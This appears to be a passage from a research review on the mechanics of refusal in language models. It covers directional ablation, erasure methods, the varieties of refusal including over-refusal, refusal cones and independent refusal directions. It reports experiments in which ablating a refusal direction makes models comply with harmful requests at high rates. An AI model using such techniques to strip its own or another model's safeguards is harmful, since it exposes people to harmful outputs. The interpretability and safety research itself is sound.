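Setting the component to zero or to its average makes it the same for every input, but the two replacements can have opposite effects. Suppose the component is 12 for harmful requests and 8 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when the component is above 9. The model will answer every request if the component is set to 0, and refuse every request if it is set to the overall average of 10. The component no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in either case, so the change in refusals depends on the replacement value as well as the lost information.

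*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no general reason for 0 to be a neutral value. If a component is normally never near 0, setting it to 0 can act as a strong signal to later layers. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) raises this concern about ablation in general. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing whole components disrupted the model so much that more of them had to be kept to maintain its performance. An experimenter who relies on zeroing alone could therefore overestimate how many parts a behavior needs.

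Removing a direction can also stop a behavior by breaking something the behavior merely requires. Suppose a model refuses when a × b ≥ 1, where a is 1 if the text is a request and 0 otherwise, and b measures how harmful the text is. A harmful request might have a = 1 and b = 3. Ablating a makes the product 0 and stops every refusal, so a is necessary for refusal, although it has nothing to do with harm. Adding to a shows that it isn't sufficient, because a harmless request has b = 0, and raising a from 1 to 2 leaves the product at 0.

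### Erasing information and checking what breaks

The refusal experiments measure how removing a direction changes one behavior. Related experiments start with a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, and test whether the model uses it. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read such information from the activations, but a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information.

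In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, used the information by erasing it and measuring whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe to detect the information, removed the directions it relied on, trained another, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. If performance recovered, the missing information was enough to account for the drop.

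BERT correctly identified 94.1% of words when they were visible in its input. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information didn't harm word prediction, so BERT didn't seem to be using it at the point where it was erased.

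Removing too many directions can make the comparison with random directions useless. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, which lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. The paper also tested a close relative of the difference-in-means, with one direction for each of the 41 types of relation. Removing those 41 directions lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94.0%. This more precise removal gave much clearer evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

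Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Ablating the difference-in-means direction makes the averages of two classes equal, so it hides a yes-or-no property, such as whether a request is harmful, from every linear classifier at that layer, at least for the texts used to compute the averages.

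Removing a direction may leave the property in a nonlinear form. If equal numbers of harmful requests lie at −1 and 1, and harmless ones lie at 0, the two groups have the same average, but squaring the numbers separates them. A later layer's MLP is nonlinear, so it might be able to do something similar.

LEACE, the method in the paper, equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change to the activations:

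x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the overall average, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Unlike zeroing, this leaves the overall average unchanged.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several models, one layer after another, recomputing the averages as they went. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24. Anyone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

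Erasing a direction at every layer matters because later layers can recover what an earlier erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Arditi and colleagues avoided this by ablating the refusal direction at every layer. But this also blocks anything else that components write along that direction, which makes it harder to tell which of the blocked signals mattered. Other components can also change their behavior in response to an ablation, which is known as self-repair.

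### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best where the model stores it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests those layers carry the fact.

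They then edited the weights of one MLP at a time to make the model state a false version of each fact. If edits worked best where the facts were, the tracing results should have predicted which edits succeeded. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with several editing methods, but the tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

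Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues proposed that the edit does this by activating a dormant pathway. They showed that these edits are nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in the MLP's activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working.

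These results apply only partly to behaviors. As with facts, an intervention on a behavior can work somewhere that the model doesn't normally use. But there is no reason to expect the same near-zero correlation for refusal. Hase and colleagues used short factual prompts and fairly small models, and each of their edits targeted a single fact. Refusal occurs in response to a wide range of requests, and researchers usually steer it through the residual stream, which is a bottleneck in a way that one MLP is not.

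Wang and Veitch provide the most direct evidence of this for a behavior. Their optimized edits worked at each of five single heads, none of which had stood out when they probed for truthfulness. They argue that if editing a location works no better than editing a random one, the behavior isn't localized there in any useful sense. Heads that the probes did pick out had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection to the information the model encodes, even if they have no special control over what it writes.

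*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined how models get plus and minus signs wrong in mathematics, and concluded that even a sharply localized site may not be usable for steering. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so if an intervention misses some of them, the others compensate. A failed steering attempt is therefore only weak evidence that a behavior isn't localized.

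### Why passing both tests still counts

Someone who trusts the steering evidence can accept these examples and reply that most fail at least one test. Ablation reveals the second route in the either-or network, provided the test requests use it. Adding to the marker for requests doesn't produce refusals. The copying network's suspect direction passes both tests, but only by giving the dormant value a size it never normally has.

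If a direction passes both tests on varied inputs, random directions of the same size have no such effect, and the altered activations resemble ones the model produces by itself, then the results are hard to explain unless the behavior normally passes through that direction. This is evidence for a causal bottleneck, though it doesn't show how many components feed it.

GPT-2 small seems to have such a bottleneck for the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for it in the residual stream after layer 8, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference by 140.7% on average, which reversed it. The drop was 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the heads that copy the name can't read, and 123.6% when they patched the entire residual stream there. These three figures are similar, whereas those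 for the MLP were far apart.

Wu and colleagues also found a single direction at this point, and patching it produced the expected name about 70% of the time. But no attention head at layer 8 was enough by itself, and even the two most important heads together produced the expected name less than 20% of the time. As in the network with fifty detectors, the information passes through one direction, but several components contribute to it.

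The refusal direction does fairly well by this standard, at least on ordinary requests without a system prompt. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between the averages without scaling it up. But they measured this difference at a single token position and added it at every position, which may not resemble anything the model does normally.

The table shows what each kind of result implies for the four senses of "localized". A result that supports localization in any of these senses does so only for the kinds of input used in the experiment.

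| Result | Low-dimensional control | Component localization | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction produces the behavior | Supports upward control | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Ablating the direction at every layer stops the behavior | Supports downward control | No evidence | Some support, if the ablation didn't break something else the behavior needs | No evidence |
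| The direction passes both tests, with random controls and natural activations | Strong support | No evidence | Good support for the direction as a bottleneck | No evidence |
| The behavior survives ablation of the direction | Counts against full downward control | No evidence | Counts against | No evidence |
| An optimized edit at a chosen component works | Some support | Little support unless edits at random components fail | No evidence | No evidence |
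| Disabling a few components stops the behavior, and disabling random ones doesn't | No evidence | Some support | Some support, if no backup route exists | No evidence |
| Other abilities survive the ablation that stops the behavior | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Supports, for the abilities in the test |

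## Kinds of refusal that survive the removal of one direction

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A text-only model may say that it can't transcribe a recording, ask for the missing half of a question, or explain that it has no childhood to describe. Arditi and colleagues extracted and tested their refusal direction on harmful and harmless instructions, so their results don't show whether these other refusals also depend on it.

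*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues) studies 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Two concern requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. "Unsupported" requests need an ability the model lacks, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person. The last kind is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind, using 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

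### Removing a safety direction

One test used 47 requests of each kind, all of which Gemma had previously refused. When a direction derived from safety refusals was ablated at every layer, Gemma refused none of the requests about crimes, hate speech and inappropriate topics, and only 11% of the general safety set. But it still refused 45% of the humanizing, ambiguous and unsupported requests, and 34% of the incomplete ones.

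The safety direction therefore accounts for only part of refusal in this wider sense, at least in Gemma. It does affect the other refusals, since removing it stopped more than half of them.

The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret. The researchers reused the requests that Gemma had refused, so the figures measure how often these models refused after the ablation, but not how much it reduced their refusals. The difference between safety and other refusals was also less clear in Llama, which still refused 43% of one set of safety requests and 40% of the humanizing ones.

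### Different directions, similar effects when added

In Gemma, the median cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of refusal was 0.57, but the values varied widely. The directions for hate speech and crimes were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests were nearly orthogonal, at 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had an average similarity of 0.97 or more.

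Adding the directions had much more uniform effects. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests in both groups. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing about half. Joad and colleagues compare the effect to a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together.

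The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. With the humanizing direction, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its own nature or limitations, for example that it was a text-based AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals treated the request as unclear. The other models followed this pattern less closely, and the humanizing direction most often made them cite safety.

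The 11 directions act most like a single knob when the model is refusing almost everything. At a strength of 30 instead of 100, each direction still made Gemma refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. Some directions therefore separate harmful from harmless requests much better than others.

The researchers also tested whether the topic of the requests explained these differences in style. They rewrote the requests used to compute a safety direction, keeping the topic but asking for something beyond the model's abilities, and computed a new direction from them. Steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five other rewrites changed the number of refusals in the intended style by seven or fewer. The reason for refusing therefore seems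 to affect the direction, but not always strongly.

### Removing directions built from one kind of refusal

The directions differed far more when they were ablated. The researchers pooled requests of all kinds that the models had refused, ablated one direction at a time, and counted how many of the requests the models no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
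| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Humanizing requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| A second set of safety requests | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Equal mix of all kinds, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Best direction meant to cover all kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

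Most directions built from a single kind of refusal did little to stop refusals. The main exceptions were in Qwen, where the over-refusal direction stopped 73.5% of refusals according to the paper's summary, but 91.8% according to its detailed results.

The last row needs a correction. The paper's summary lists these figures under a direction mixed equally from all 11 kinds, but its detailed results list them under other directions. Qwen's 87.1% came from a direction built only from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset. The figures for Llama and Gemma came from directions built from short questions of various kinds that the models had refused crisply, and each is the best of five samples. An equal mix stopped fewer than half of the refusals on average.

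The Llama column is also less reliable because its pool consisted of requests that Qwen had refused. Llama may never have refused some of them, but the count would still include those as refusals that the ablation stopped.

The low figures are weak evidence that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, because the general safety direction barely worked even on its own kind. In Gemma, removing it stopped only 2.5% of safety and content-policy refusals, while removing another direction built from WildGuardMix stopped 95.7% of them. The kind of refusal can't explain that gap, and ordinary sampling noise can't either, since directions from separate WildGuardMix samples had an average similarity of 0.98 in Gemma.

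The extraction method may therefore matter as much as the kind of refusal the vectors came from. Arditi and colleagues compared candidates from many layers and token positions and kept the one whose ablation worked best. Joad and colleagues used one layer and position for all the directions they removed from a given model, and that choice might not have suited every direction.

### One bottleneck or several routes

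Even if directions from one kind of refusal transfer poorly to others, all refusals could pass through the same bottleneck. For example, a model might refuse whenever x₁ ≥ 1 and use x₂ and x₃ only to record the reason. If a harmful request gives (2, 3, 0), an incomplete one gives (2, 0, 3), and a benign one gives (0, 0, 0), the directions for the two kinds of refusal have a cosine similarity of only 4/13, or about 0.31.

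Ablating the direction for harmful requests moves the incomplete request to about (1.38, −0.92, 3). The model still refuses it because x₁ is above 1. Averaging the directions for the two kinds of request gives (2, 1.5, 1.5), and ablating that direction brings x₁ to 0 for both requests. Averaging helps because it shrinks the parts of each direction that represent the reason for refusing.

Ablating a mixed direction can also stop refusals when there is no shared bottleneck. In the earlier network with two routes to refusal, ablating a direction that combined both reduced a request's signal from 2 to 1, which was still enough for a refusal. If the threshold were 1.5, the same ablation would stop refusals through either route. But the effect shrinks as the number of routes grows. With 11 orthogonal routes of equal strength, removing the average would weaken each by only one eleventh. If ablating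 a mixed direction stops many kinds of refusal, that is therefore evidence that they share a component.

Qwen provides stronger evidence, because its best general direction came only from safety requests, yet removing it still stopped 75.7% of the refusals caused by missing information or missing abilities. In Gemma, removing the best direction stopped 96.9% of safety and content-policy refusals but only 40.6% of the others. In Llama, the figures were 78.9% and 52.2%. These results suggest that most safety refusals, and a smaller, varying share of the rest, pass through a bottleneck.

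### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on benign requests that the model answered. Adding the directions of the top ten latents raised refusals and over-refusals together, much as the original vectors had. Adding the directions of random latents had weaker and less consistent effects.

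They concluded that all refusals draw on a core of shared latents, which would explain why any of the directions can cause a refusal. Other latents are specific to a style or subject, such as short expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers, and shape how the model refuses.

The evidence for the size of this core has problems. The researchers took the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each kind of refusal and reported that all 11 lists shared between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer. But any latent shared by all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair, and at every layer some pairs shared fewer than 800. The overlap is still large, but some of it may come from comparing nearly every kind of refusal with the same benign requests. A cutoff of 1,000 is also high, given that ten latents are enough to steer the model.

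The shared latents also lack clear meanings. The researchers asked GPT-4 to describe each latent from the texts that activated it most. From the combined data, it described latent 7137 as responding to requests with missing input, but from the data about crimes, it described the same latent as responding to requests about malware and doxxing. A core of shared latents is still plausible, but overlap and successful steering don't show that every kind of refusal depends on it.

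*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives better-controlled evidence of a shared component. It compares refusals based on missing knowledge with refusals based on safety, using 213 sets of requests matched for topic and wording. For example, a model might decline to find a phone number because the person doesn't exist or because the number is private. Each set also includes an answerable version of both requests.

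In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. In Gemma, the similarities between the general safety direction and the directions for missing information or abilities were much lower, between 0.13 and 0.31. Differences in wording and subject may have made the mechanisms in the Gemma comparison look more distinct than they are, although the two studies also used different layers and models.

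The shared part didn't transfer equally well between the two kinds of refusal. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Representations of the reason for refusing diverged sharply only in the final layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, but their steering tests didn't remove the shared part, so the tests don't show that both kinds of refusal need it.

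### Recognizing harm and refusing

Even refusals based on safety involve more than one representation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognizing harm from refusing by looking at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

The model made two kinds of mistakes: it answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, its representations of these requests were closer to those of other requests with the same harmfulness. At the last token before the reply, after the chat template's closing tokens, they were closer to those of requests the model had treated the same way, so a harmful request that it answered resembled harmless ones that it answered.

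The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing that judgment. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' representation of harmfulness.

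Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from the tokens after the instruction, so it probably represents refusal more than harmfulness. Ablating it could therefore stop a model from refusing a request that the model still represents as harmful.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction might mainly produce words associated with refusal, and called it an interesting question whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

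An example in their slides adds to this doubt. When the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction seems to push the model toward "No" whether or not that is correct. The experiment is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change it.

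*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar separation with less of this ambiguity. The researchers steered reasoning models on a content classification task. Steering away from compliance made the models say they couldn't assist, while steering away from perceived harmfulness made them classify the content as safe.

### How harm latents affect refusal latents

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether representations of harm cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with the latents most aligned with the refusal direction and kept 20 with large estimated effects for each of seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were kept for every category. Intervening on these shared latents stopped refusals more effectively than intervening on the others, so they treated the shared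 latents as representing refusal and the rest as representing particular harms.

Yeo and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the harm latents by −3. This reduced the activity of the refusal latents at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while intervening on much larger sets of random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%. This supports the idea that recognizing harm triggers refusal, but multiplying by −3 reverses and amplifies the harm signal rather than only removing it. They also acknowledge that they may have missed relevant latents because they searched only among those near the refusal direction. Their method is therefore poorly suited to finding a second refusal mechanism that uses a different direction.

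The refusal latents were most active on the chat template's closing tokens, which fits Zhao and colleagues' findings. They had chosen that position partly because models refuse less when those tokens are missing. Yeo and colleagues saw the same drop but attributed it to the unfamiliar prompt format, so the drop alone isn't good evidence that refusal forms at those tokens.

### What counts as a surviving refusal

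Joad and colleagues measured refusals with WildGuard, an automatic classifier. WildGuard matched the judgment of three human annotators 96.3% of the time when all three agreed, and matched the majority 89.5% of the time across all replies. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before giving partial help. For instance, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, a model asked what food the friend liked, and WildGuard counted this as a refusal.

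The refusals that persisted after ablation were replies to incomplete or unsupported requests, where we would expect such replies anyway. A model that asks for a missing document after ablation may be giving a sensible answer. A model that can't process audio still can't transcribe a recording after a direction is removed, so it can only decline or make something up. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes labels that separate explicit refusals from implicit ones and from partial compliance, which a yes-or-no measure can't do.

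The opposite error can make an ablation look more effective than it is. Yeo and colleagues found that strong interventions sometimes made a model repeat a word endlessly or answer a different question. Such replies contain no stock refusal phrase, so a search for those phrases would count the refusal as removed. Yeo and colleagues instead used a classifier that checks whether the reply does what the user asked.

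### Incomplete removal and separate mechanisms

Measurement problems probably don't explain all of the refusals that remained in Gemma. If even some are genuine, the safety direction isn't complete for refusal in general, although it could still be nearly complete for refusals of harmful requests. Completeness depends on which behavior we mean, and "refusal" covers both deciding to withhold help and honestly saying that the model can't provide it.

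Refusals that survive the removal of one direction don't necessarily have a separate mechanism. They might depend on the same bottleneck as the other refusals and survive because the removed vector was poorly aligned with it, in which case removing a better vector would stop them. Even if removing a vector stopped refusal on every test request, the model could still have backup mechanisms, since Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed. Evidence for separate mechanisms has to come from directions that control refusal independently of one another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports finding such directions.

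## Refusal cones and independent refusal directions

Subtracting averages gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would control refusal just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimization. They specified what a refusal direction should do, then adjusted a random vector in small steps until it did those things.

A refusal direction had to have two properties. Monotonic scaling means that adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and subtracting more makes it less likely. Surgical ablation means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its replies to harmless ones.

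The researchers tested this on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating an optimized direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. In Llama 3 8B, an automatic grader's score for harmful compliance was 2.9% with no intervention, 79.7% with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 80.3% with the optimized one ablated. Ablating the optimized directions also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, less than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. The difference-in-means direction is therefore one of several whose ablation stops refusals, and it is not the most selective.

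### Cones in which every direction works

To find whole regions of such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized several vectors at once. They kept the vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and gave each a length of 1. These vectors span a cone:

{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

A cone contains every combination of a set of vectors with non-negative coefficients, except the zero vector, which has no direction. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a vector that strengthens refusal would weaken refusal. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and with three, it is like the corner of a room where two walls meet the floor. If every direction in the cone controls refusal, it is a concept cone.

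A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers tested 256 random ones from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but the least effective directions in a cone became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they weakened faster in smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. Adding directions was more reliable than removing them, and most directions could still induce refusal even in the larger cones.

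In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective when the cone grew to five dimensions. The researchers also tried several directions from a cone on each request and counted only the most effective one. Results improved up to four dimensions but not with a fifth. They concluded that this model probably doesn't support a five-dimensional cone. "Up to five" is therefore the largest dimension the search reached, and the fifth dimension doesn't work equally well in every model.

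### How one mechanism can produce a cone

Suppose a harmful request gives the activation x = (2, 2), and the model refuses if x₁ + x₂ is at least 3. The total is 4, so the model refuses. The activation extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 units along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), so ablating r subtracts (1.68, 2.24) and leaves (0.32, −0.24), with a total of 0.08. Ablating the first axis instead leaves (0, 2), with a total of 2. Both totals are below 3, so the model answers the request in either case.

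Removing any other direction between the two axes also leaves a total between 0 and 2. Adding 3 units along any of these directions to a harmless request at (0, 0) gives a total of at least 3, so the model refuses. The directions between the axes therefore form a two-dimensional concept cone, even though the model has only one mechanism, which compares one sum with one threshold.

A single mechanism can also explain why the weakest directions get worse in larger cones. If the activation has N coordinates, each equal to 2, and the model adds them up, removing one axis takes away only 1/N of the total, which is half in two dimensions but a fifth in five. Adding a vector along one axis has 1/√N of the effect of adding one of the same length along the best direction. This fraction shrinks more slowly and is still about 45% in five dimensions, which fits the finding that directions from large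 cones are better at inducing refusal than at removing it.

The example also shows why different directions can work best on different requests. A request at (4, 0) also has a total of 4, but removing the first axis brings the total to 0, while removing the second doesn't change it. A cone is therefore good evidence that many directions control refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms.

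*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, involving unanswerable factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B sometimes declines and sometimes answers by making something up. Kazei obtained three refusal directions, one from a linear classifier, one from a sparse autoencoder latent and one by optimization. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees. Adding any one of them near the end of the network, just before the model wrote its first word, made most of the invented answers begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of".

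Only about a third of these replies became refusals, whichever direction Kazei used. The proportion was the same when he left the activations unchanged and made the model begin with the opening word. This suggests that all three directions acted by changing the first word. The test used only 30 questions, too few to establish that the rates were equal. Kazei also intervened close to the output, so the test doesn't show whether the directions would have different effects in earlier layers.

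Other work suggests that this is common. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 random directions at right angles to the steering vector for each of five traits, and nearly all of the random directions had little effect. Adding one of those directions to the steering vector therefore gives a different vector with almost the same effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors found by different methods act through similar circuits.

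Knowing what each of a cone's basis vectors represents would help show whether the vectors belong to different mechanisms. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found similar cones for judging statements true or false, but could not yet give the basis vectors meaningful labels.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, so removing one from an activation doesn't change how far that activation extends along the others. But this holds only at the point of removal. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are an activation's coordinates along two of these directions, and a later layer adds x₁ to x₂. An activation of (3, 0) then becomes (3, 3). If we remove the first direction before that layer, the layer adds 0 and the result is (0, 0), so the removal has changed x₂ as well, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

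Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. They optimized a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the activations of later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions r and s are representationally independent if, at every layer,

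cos(x, r) = cos(x with s ablated, r)

cos(x, s) = cos(x with r ablated, s)

Here x is the activation at that layer, and the cosine measures how closely x aligns with the direction. The ablation applies at all layers, so the comparison includes any indirect effects that build up across layers. The researchers added a penalty to their optimization for differences between the two sides of each equation, so the directions they found are only approximately independent. The penalty covered the first 90% of layers, because applying it too near the output constrained what the model could write.

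The researchers found a direction that was independent of the difference-in-means direction and still controlled refusal. They then looked for more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones. Several removed refusals far more effectively than random vectors, but later directions had less effect. In one model, ablating the first of these directions led to harmful compliance about 36% of the time, compared with 53% to 80% for the difference-in-means direction across the seven models.

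In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional independent direction increased compliance. Removing four together had more effect than removing the difference-in-means direction, though the gains then became small. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues took these results as evidence that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

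The evidence is stronger for independent signals than for independent mechanisms. In the example with x = (2, 2), suppose a later layer writes x₁ + x₂ to a third coordinate, x₃, and the model refuses if x₃ is at least 3. Removing either x₁ or x₂ leaves the other unchanged. If the rest of the activation is so large that removing either one barely changes the activation's length, the two directions are almost exactly representationally independent. Removing one lowers x₃ from 4 to 2 and removing both lowers it to 0, so the effects add up, even though both signals feed the same decision.

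Removing a single independent direction stopped some refusals, so the directions also don't look like backup routes that could each produce a refusal alone. If every harmful request activated several such routes, the model would still refuse after losing one. The result fits a model that adds up several signals, though the experiments don't rule out separate routes for different requests.

### Several signals that feed one direction

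Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found direct evidence that several signals contribute to one main direction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests presented in disguises such as fiction or role-play. They then fitted a linear map to the change in the model's activations and split the map into orthogonal components, ordered from largest to smallest.

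In the later layers, the largest component predicted well whether the model would refuse. Removing the largest component of layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Several smaller components at layer 14 responded more to how a request was presented than to whether it was harmful. One responded to hypothetical or fictional framing and tended to weaken the largest component of layer 25. Another responded to wording common in role-play and tended to strengthen it.

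Removing one of these smaller components stopped the model from refusing one style of disguised request, but the model still refused the others. When Pan and colleagues removed most of the smaller components but not the main one, the model refused less often, and the activations' projection onto the main direction changed. The smaller components therefore seem to influence refusal at least partly through the main one.

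With supervised fine-tuning, Pan and colleagues needed only one component to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and returned to one in the last layer. The components describe only what the fine-tuning changed, so if the model could already recognize harmful content, that ability might not appear among them.

### Objections to the cone experiments

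Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all their directions on the same target texts. They generated these texts with the difference-in-means direction, ablating it to produce answers to harmful requests and adding it to produce refusals of harmless ones. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

This choice could make the count too high or too low. An optimizer trained to reproduce the effects of one direction may find many other ways to control the same mechanism, which would make refusal look more varied than it is. It is also unlikely to find kinds of refusal that the original direction doesn't produce, so the count could leave those out.

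Optimization can also find directions that work but that the model doesn't normally use, as Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random heads suggest. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their independent directions with random vectors, which shows that the effect isn't just general damage. Running the same optimization inside small random subspaces would be a better control, because it would show how easily the method finds a working direction anywhere.

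The large angles between refusal directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) changed refusal by moving activations in directions far from the difference-in-means direction, but they note that this separation doesn't show that one direction is insufficient.

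Even if all five dimensions are genuine, a low-dimensional subspace still controls refusal. Five dimensions are about 0.3% of the residual stream's dimensions in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.1% in Qwen2.5 14B.

### How many dimensions refusal has

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions refusal has, partly because they count different things. One count is the smallest number of dimensions that gives full control over refusal, and another is the number of dimensions in the largest cone in which every direction works. In the example where the model adds x₁ and x₂, the first count is one, because removing a single direction is enough to stop refusal, and the second is two.

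Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured the smallest number of directions needed to control a behavior in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a behavior as one-dimensional if one direction could reliably induce and suppress it and further directions added little. Refusal of harmful requests met this standard in both models. Several different directions worked about equally well, which agrees with the cone experiments.

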